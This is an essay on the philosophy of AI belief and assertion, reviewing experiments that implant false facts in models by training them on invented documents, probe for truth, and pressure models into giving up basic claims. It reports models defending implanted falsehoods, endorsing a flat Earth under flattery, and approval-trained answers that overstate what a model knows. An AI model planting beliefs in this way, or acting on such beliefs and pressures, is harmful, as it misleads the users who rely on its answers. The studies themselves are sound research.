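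A believer should use a belief even in situations that don't mention it. To test this, Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend on how hot its ovens run. The prompt and the invented documents usually led the model to apply the implanted claims, except for some of the blatantly false ones, while direct editing mostly failed to do so.

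Only training on documents had effects that lasted when the models were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Models that had read the claim in a prompt often abandoned it, but those trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made little difference in a test with a different model, Qwen3-32B, which could mention that 350°F was the common advice and still settle on 450°F.

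On a dispositionalist view, the model trained on documents fits much of the profile of someone who believes that cakes bake at 450°F. The gravity claim produced an in-between case, like the driver who says the bridge is closed but heads for it every morning. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

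Ordinary truth probes usually marked the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, even when the claims came only from a prompt. This seems to conflict with the role-play study, where prompting changed the internal states very little. One possible explanation is that a persuasive account of a false fact looks like evidence for it, whereas a description of Darwin gives a model no reason to think that the aether exists. Another is that the probes detected what was true according to the prompt, which would explain why the model gave up the claim so easily when told to say what it really believed.

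In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to separate the false ones from truths. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. Among the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents, however, they missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five dated before. Detecting a falsehood also doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe could respond to traces of that difference.

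How deeply a model holds a belief is separate from whether the belief is justified, because the same procedure could implant a truth just as deeply. Whether the implanted belief is justified depends on the theory of justification. The model is in roughly the position of someone who has read 40,000 forged documents that all agree. An evidentialist would say that this person is justified, as Renée is when a demon deceives her, but it is doubtful whether a model still *has* evidence from documents it can no longer consult. A simple reliabilist would say that the belief isn't justified, because learning from forgeries is an unreliable process.

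### Do models hold on to basic claims?

People don't usually give up obvious truths because someone keeps pressing them. Martin Smith thought justified beliefs should be resilient in this way. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models would keep five claims that seem central to what anyone believes: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, holding five conversations with each model about each claim.

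The conversations contained no evidence against the claims. In some, the user appealed to friendship and asked the model to trust them over its training data. In others, the user argued that the model only repeats patterns and so can't know anything, used its earlier concessions against it, or criticised its way of arguing. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement.

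Every model eventually gave way. The older ones usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough to persuade all of them. DeepSeek Reasoner declared that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be "vulnerable". Some of the newer models resisted these appeals and pointed out the manipulation. They gave way only to the philosophical arguments. Typically, they admitted that they couldn't independently check their own reasoning, then accepted that they should therefore suspend judgement about the particular claim.

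These results show that the models can back down, but not how often they do. One failure in five conversations was enough to count, and endorsing a falsehood counted the same as suspending judgement. Sokol and colleagues also didn't test people. A philosophy student may say in a seminar that she can't be certain she has hands, but still pick up her bag when she leaves. To test whether a model had stopped believing that 2 + 2 = 4, one could ask it in the same conversation to add up a restaurant bill. If it added correctly, a dispositionalist would have little reason to think the belief had gone.

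Sokol and colleagues accept that a model may just be accommodating the user without any change in its internal states. They conclude that these claims don't function as core beliefs under such pressure, but the models could still have ordinary beliefs. For dispositionalists, the result is evidence that those beliefs are less steady.

How firmly a model holds a belief is also a poor guide to whether the belief is justified. The misaligned Llama stood by its claims in 56% of cases, but by ordinary truths in only 35%. A model trained on invented documents would defend a wrong oven temperature throughout a debate. People respond badly to evidence both when they give up a well-supported belief for the sake of friendship and when they keep a false belief after hearing good arguments against it. To assess justification, researchers need to vary the evidence.

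### Does confidence follow the evidence?

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, did this with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. They treated belief as a degree of confidence, as Bayesians do. On this view, evidence $E$ supports a hypothesis $H$ if $P(H \mid E)$ is greater than $P(H)$, and is irrelevant to it if the two are equal. The models answered questions with different kinds of passage in the prompt and stated how confident they were in each answer. GPT-4o's average results on 200 science questions were:

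| Passage in the prompt | Stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| Correct explanation | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Correct explanation with false sentences added | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Right answer reached by a guess or vague memory | 90.2% | 88% |
| False explanation | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Explanation for a different question | 86.1% | 70% |

Good evidence raised the model's confidence, as it should. But irrelevant passages lowered it, and passages that contradicted themselves left the model almost as confident as purely correct ones did. Kim and colleagues concluded that, by Bayesian standards, language models don't have justified beliefs. They add that Bayesianism is only one theory and that their results don't settle whether models have beliefs or knowledge.

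The conclusion is stronger than the figures support, because the model states its confidence in whatever answer it gives. Suppose a model is asked which part of an animal cell converts food into energy. Without a passage, it answers "mitochondria" with a confidence of 0.9. After reading a passage that wrongly names chloroplasts, it answers "chloroplasts" with a confidence of 0.8. Its stated confidence has hardly changed, but its confidence in mitochondria has presumably fallen sharply. To test the Bayesian rules, an experiment would have to track the model's confidence in the same answer before and after it reads the passage.

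Evidentialists and reliabilists could also disagree about the self-contradictory passages. An evidentialist may think that a reader should be less confident when a passage contradicts itself. But GPT-4o was about as accurate with these passages as with the correct ones, probably because its training had already given it enough information to identify the false sentences. A reliabilist could therefore say that its confidence was equally appropriate in both cases.

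The clearest failure involved arithmetic. When GPT-3.5-turbo read misleading solutions to school mathematics problems, its average confidence rose from 74% to 93%, while it answered only 2% of the problems correctly. The model is now old and the experiment did not compare it with people, but its confidence was unjustified on either theory. Even a model that adjusted its confidence correctly might not base its answers on the evidence, since the studies of stated reasons found that the reasons a model gives can differ from what influences its answers.

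### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede argue that measuring internal states can't show whether a model believes something, because such measurements don't distinguish belief from acceptance. The philosopher Michael Bratman describes acceptance as treating a claim as settled for some practical purpose. Someone budgeting for a new house may accept, to be safe, that it will cost as much as the highest estimate, without believing it. If they were offered a bet on the final cost, they would rely on what they actually believe. A belief responds to evidence and stays the same across situations, whereas acceptance changes with what is at stake.

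Belief and acceptance could both guide a model's behaviour, be consistent with its other states and occur across many topics, so an internal state might pass most of the tests for belief and still be only an acceptance. To tell them apart, Friedman and Duede say, researchers must see how the model behaves as the stakes, the evidence, the available tools and the earlier conversation change. In a comparison they borrow from neuroscience, nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. Researchers have to see what birds do before they can investigate how feathers help.

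This is a good objection to relying on probes alone. It is less clear that behaviour should always come first, because each kind of evidence can correct the other. A model playing Darwin behaves very much like someone who believes in the aether, but the probe gave a reason to doubt that it did. The model's retreat under questioning pointed the same way, though the two measures agreed only weakly on single claims. Only about 27% of claims with high probe scores survived the challenge, compared with about 7% of those with low scores.

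Smolin and Wilder's experiment already provides some of the behavioural evidence that Friedman and Duede want. It varied the stakes through bets and penalties for error, and the same value of $z$ predicted the strongest models' decisions throughout. If those models had merely accepted that a patient was ill whenever missing the disease carried a heavy penalty, the estimates inferred from their high-stakes decisions should have differed from those inferred from their low-stakes ones. The weaker models' reluctance to bet looks more like acceptance, though it could also be caution about betting.

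But the stakes in these prompts were imaginary points, which the model could not use for anything. A stronger test would give an agent a real task and vary the stakes and the evidence one at a time. If both its choices and its probe scores implied the same degree of belief whatever the stakes, but a different degree when the evidence changed, acceptance would be a much less plausible explanation.

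## Can a system assert what it does not believe?

If a colleague says that a meeting starts at two, we conclude that she believes it. Users often draw the same conclusion about chatbots, which write just as fluently. The inference works for people because they mostly assert what they believe. Whether it works for a language model depends partly on whether the model asserts anything.

### What asserting adds to a sentence

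The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) defines asserting as the act of claiming that something is the case. A speaker can produce a meaningful sentence without asserting anything. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives the example of someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. The sentence is true and she understands it, but she hasn't claimed anything about Chad.

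Asserting something doesn't require believing it, since liars assert things they think are false. But many philosophers hold that only something capable of belief can assert. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that the idea of assertion is tied to deciding whether to say what one believes, and that a machine unable to make that decision would assert only in an impoverished sense.

Philosophers disagree about when an assertion is proper. The main proposals are that people should assert only what they know, only what they believe, or only what they have good reason to believe. Whichever rule is correct, a statement that breaks it is still an assertion, but it leaves the speaker open to criticism.

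The knowledge rule, which says that you should assert only what you know, is among the most prominent proposals in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*. Timothy Williamson defended it in 2000. The rule explains why it seems wrong to tell someone flatly that their lottery ticket has lost when you know only the odds. Even if the ticket did lose, they could complain that you didn't know that. But under this rule, even an honest mistake is a violation. Someone who looks at a white wall under a hidden red lamp and says the wall is red has broken the rule without being careless.

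Jennifer Lackey holds that a speaker should assert something only if it is reasonable for them to believe it and they assert it at least partly for that reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*, other philosophers hold that some contexts require knowledge while justified belief is enough in others. A doctor who tells a patient "it's cancer" plausibly needs better grounds than someone chatting about the weather.

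### The creationist teacher

Lackey's best-known case, which Carter and Nickel quote in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*, describes a teacher who has good reasons for a claim she does not believe. Stella teaches fourth grade and believes in creationism as a matter of faith. She recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her, but thinks her duty as a teacher is to present what the evidence supports. After consulting reliable books, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her, and they seem to learn something that she neither believes nor knows.

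| Speaker | Knows it? | Believes it? | Has good reason to believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stella, on human evolution | No | No | Yes |
| The person who calls the white wall red | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone who believes a ticket has lost because of the odds | No | Yes | Disputed |

If Stella's statement is proper, both the knowledge rule and the belief rule are wrong. The case also challenges the idea that a speaker can pass on knowledge only if she has it herself. Paul Faulkner replies that someone earlier in the chain, such as a textbook author, did know. Carter and Nickel therefore describe a chain in which nobody knows. Three religious physicists expect an experiment to show no sign of a certain particle. One detects it, and the other two repeat the experiment and approve the paper. All three work carefully, but none believes the result, which Stella then teaches.

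Robert Audi objects that Stella would teach whatever her school required, true or false, so the children's belief isn't safe. If they have reason to think that the school teaches only truths, they may know what she teaches, but not purely on her word. Carter and Nickel answer by having Stella choose the material for the physics class. Audi's worry is stronger for a language model, because its training may have rewarded answers that people liked as well as answers that were true.

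Learning something from a speaker is therefore poor evidence that the speaker believes it. But Stella is very different from a system with no beliefs, because she teaches evolution because she believes the evidence favours it. Carter and Nickel contrast her with Ian, an eight-year-old who repeats an internet provider's instructions to his father without understanding them. His father fixes the router, but Ian acted more like a voice message than a witness. A language model that copies a date from a document might resemble Ian, and would resemble Stella only if it gave the date because the evidence supports it.

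### Do chatbots assert?

Williams and Bayne take seriously the view that chatbots make assertions. Chatbots exist in their present form partly because their answers are informative often enough to be useful. They also seem to use sentences in different ways. A false sentence counts as an error in an answer to a factual question, but not in a short story that a user asked for. When a user challenges an answer, a chatbot can usually defend, explain or withdraw it, as people do with their assertions.

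In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for a system to make assertions. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning that they serve to describe how things are, and the people who deal with the system must be able to sanction it. The outputs of a model that has had only its initial training lack this function. The outputs of models that developers have tuned for correctness, or for keeping to their sources, may have it, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that nobody can sanction these models.

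According to Williams and Bayne, this kind of sanction requires that people keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive to their opinion. But Butlin and Viebahn think that losing credibility can be bad only for something that is conscious or cares about something. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to complaints, but it doesn't seem to assert anything, and pressing the button doesn't seem to punish it.

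The thermometer may seem unable to assert for the simpler reason that it can't do anything else with its readings. If it could also explain them and draw conclusions from them, the example would be less clear. The requirement that losing credibility be bad for the speaker is also hard to apply to an agent that needs its user's trust to finish a long task. If such an agent cares about the task even in a minimal sense, losing that trust is bad for it. Even if chatbots failed this requirement, that wouldn't show they have no beliefs, since a dog may believe its owner is home though it can't assert anything.

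Perhaps someone else, such as its owner, asserts things through the chatbot. Philip Nickel compared machine speech to the request of a young girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks, but he is responsible for the request. The comparison fits when a police department agrees to take responsibility for the fines its system issues. It fits a general chatbot less well, since nobody has endorsed its answers in advance. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds that the commitments people take on in speech hold between particular speakers. If a friend tells you that a shop is open, you can ask her how she knows, but a chatbot's owner who never saw its answer is poorly placed to respond to that question.

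Williams and Bayne place chatbots in an intermediate category, proto-assertion. When a parent asks a toddler what she did today and she says "Zoo!", it's unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo, because she has only some of the abilities that assertion involves, and some of those only in part. Chatbots have a different mix of these abilities. They follow the norms of assertion more closely than toddlers do, but their reasoning about other people's minds has been brittle. They may even have something like intentions, since researchers have found internal states that represent a task, such as translating into Spanish, and can start or stop the task by changing those states.

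Treating assertion as a matter of degree avoids forcing a yes-or-no answer on a mixed case, but it doesn't settle whether a listener should infer a belief. A toddler's "Zoo!" is good evidence that she believes she went to the zoo, even if it falls short of a full assertion, because she would be unlikely to say it otherwise. A chatbot's statement could be closer to a full assertion in other ways and still be weaker evidence of what the chatbot believes.

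### Fiction and respect

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless. On standard theories, words get their meaning from a speaker's intentions, from conventions the speaker follows or from suitable causal links to the world, and Mallory thinks chatbots lack all of these. In Mallory's account, users take part in a kind of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks, much as an audience can treat a banana as Brutus's dagger regardless of what the farmer who grew it intended.

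Make-believe can convey facts. If someone says the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener pretends that Italy is a boot and learns where Crotone is. Mallory thinks a person can similarly learn that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso by asking Siri. This explains how users can learn from chatbots without being deluded about them.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues instead that a chatbot's sentences have meanings and can be true or false, whether or not the chatbot performs any speech act. This seems a simpler account of what users do. Someone who checks whether Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso is testing the sentence, and needn't pretend that anybody claimed it. Williams and Bayne also object that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator and treats the chatbot as just a more effective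 prop.

Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that chatbots can't assert because they lack respect for their listeners. He is interested in assertion as a way of passing on knowledge by giving one's word. At its best, this requires a cooperative speaker, someone disposed to take the listener's goal into account when deciding what to say. He calls this disposition discursive respect. In a joint activity, respect calls for respect in return, since anyone who benefits from a partner's consideration without returning it is taking advantage. So if language models had discursive respect for us, we would owe them respect. Almotahari thinks we don't owe them respect, and he concludes that they lack discursive respect.

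Almotahari's argument is a reply to people who say that it makes no difference whether a human or a computer reads an airport announcement, because passengers learn the same thing either way. He can agree that they learn it, but say that they learn it as they would from a clock. His argument is weakest where it moves from what we owe the models to what they are like. Researchers can test whether a model adjusts its answers to a user's goal. If it does, a critic can ask why that isn't discursive respect, and it isn't enough to reply that we owe the model nothing.

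### The charge of bullshit

In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word. A liar pays attention to the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care about it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do.

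Hicks and his colleagues distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, in which the speaker also intends to mislead people about what he is doing. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has a mind, because it either has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to tell the truth, or has intentions that come from how it was designed, which was to produce convincing text.

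Fisher replies that this assumes too much about a mindless system. Indifference may itself be a state of mind, and a system without intentions may not be saying anything, just as wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. She suggests that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, which models can do but need not. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave her a detailed account of the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. A month later, the same prompt produced a reply that there was no record of such an incident.

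In *Output first*, Wyatt sets out the objections of David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, who think the charge of bullshit also denies too much. Some models have been trained for correctness and appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. The charge also covers every output alike. Wyatt contrasts a list of five articles that don't exist with a report that finds real flaws in a draft paper, and most people would call only the list bullshit.

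Wyatt proposes judging only the output, without considering the speaker's state of mind. Under this proposal, a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. But a careful scientist's honest mistake could fit this definition, and Frankfurt wanted to contrast such mistakes with bullshit. Fisher's version keeps the contrast, and researchers can apply it by looking at whether any assessment of truth inside the model affects its answer.

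*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human approval causes a similar fault. If a model says that a meeting is at 3 p.m. without access to a calendar, it implies that it is in a position to know when it isn't. The criticism is fair for that answer, but wouldn't apply if the model had looked up the time. Calling the answer an improper assertion also assumes that the model can assert, which Butlin and Viebahn deny.

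### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore observed that it seems absurd to say sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though both halves could be true, since it often rains without the speaker knowing. The usual explanation is that by asserting the first half, the speaker represents herself as believing it, and then she denies that she does. The absurdity disappears if she is only reading the words aloud.

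Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used the paradox to test whether language models understand what assertion requires of a speaker. They gave 12 models sentences built from 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and asked whether it made sense for a woman called Robin to say them. Except for Claude Haiku 5.5 when it reasoned before answering, the models ranked the sentences as people do, accepting Moore's kind of sentence less often than an ordinary one and more often than a plain contradiction. Rewording the sentences generally didn't make them more acceptable.

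The researchers then changed the situation and kept the words. A teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from her worksheet and add a comment. The worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Now the remark is perfectly sensible. The table gives the average change in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points, when Robin was reading aloud:

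| What Robin says | Models reasoning first | Models answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| The worksheet sentence, "but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |
| The worksheet sentence, "but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |

Most of the models evidently responded to the difference between reading and asserting. If the classroom setting had only made them more lenient, the other two sentences would have gained as much.

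Zheng and colleagues next tested whether the models' judgements depend on reasoning about the speaker. They described 12 situations and had each model rate how likely the speaker, Robin, was to say that a claim is true, that it is false, that she doesn't know, or a sentence of Moore's kind. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. A speaker who followed the evidence could say that it is safe, but nearly all the models' simulated speakers were willing to say that it isn't. Overall, three of the four model families best fitted the belief rule, under which Stella shouldn't have taught her class about evolution.

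This supports the belief rule less than it may seem to, because the models rated what Robin was *likely* to say. People who are afraid of a skywalk often say it isn't safe, whether or not they should.

In a separate test, the models heard a sentence and rated which situations Robin might be in. A listener who reasons about the speaker should follow Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{situation} \mid \text{sentence}) \propto P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{sentence} \mid \text{situation})$$

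A situation in which Robin would never say the sentence should get no probability. The models often broke this rule. Many treated the skywalk situation as a possible source of Moore's sentence, even though their own simulated speaker would never have said it there. When the models reasoned first, they accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations that their speaker had ruled out, depending on the model family. Some of these violations may come from the method, which reduced each rating to possible or impossible, even though a sentence that is very unlikely in a situation can still have come from it.

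The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning, which suggests another source for the models' judgements. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models know that such sentences are absurd but don't treat the absurdity as a limit on what a speaker would say. They caution, however, that written reasoning may not reveal what produced an answer.

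The models therefore capture a good deal about assertion, including that the same words can be absurd as a claim and sensible as a reading. But they were classifying Robin's statements, and a system could do that correctly without asserting or believing anything, just as a tennis umpire can tell a legal serve from a fault without being able to serve. The mismatch doesn't show that models can't assert, either. People made assertions long before Moore described the paradox, and most couldn't explain what is wrong with his sentence.

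A more direct test would use what a model says in its own voice. Suppose a chatbot states that Einstein was born on 14 March and then, when the user asks whether it believes this, replies that it is an AI and has no beliefs. Together, the answers amount to Moore's sentence. The second answer undermines the first if the chatbot was asserting the date, but not if it was doing something more like reading aloud. The denial doesn't show which it was doing, because developers can train a model to say either that it has beliefs or that it doesn't.

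### From statements to beliefs

A statement is good evidence of a belief if the speaker would be much less likely to make it without the belief. We can measure this with the likelihood ratio that separated the widget inspectors. Here it is the chance that the speaker makes the statement if she believes it, divided by the chance that she makes it if she doesn't. The ratio is high for the colleague who says when the meeting starts, because if she didn't know, she would probably say so. It is close to 1 for Stella's lesson, because she would teach evolution whatever she believed about it.

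A language model's fluency is little evidence that it believes what it says, since it can write just as smoothly about a birthday it has made up. Suppose a model always states the birthdays it has retained, believes those, and has no belief about the others. If it also makes up a date in 95% of the other cases, it is only $1/0.95$, or about 1.05, times as likely to give a date when it has a belief as when it has none. If it declines in all but 4% of those cases, it is 25 times as likely. Training a model to admit ignorance therefore makes its statements better evidence of what it believes, if it believes anything.

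The inference from assertion to belief fails when something other than belief determines a model's words, such as the role of Darwin, a user's appeal to friendship or a document it is summarising. The inference is stronger when the model gives the same answer in its own voice however the user words the question, relies on that answer in other tasks, and changes it in response to evidence but not flattery, because belief explains more of this behaviour than imitation of a particular sentence would.

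A system's words can be very strong evidence of its internal state even if that state is not a belief. A talking clock says "ten past four" only when its mechanism has reached that time, but few people would say that the clock believes it. Whether a language model's internal state counts as a belief depends on what belief requires. If it does count, a fluent statement of the belief still doesn't show what the belief is based on, because the model's parameters contain no record of its reasons.
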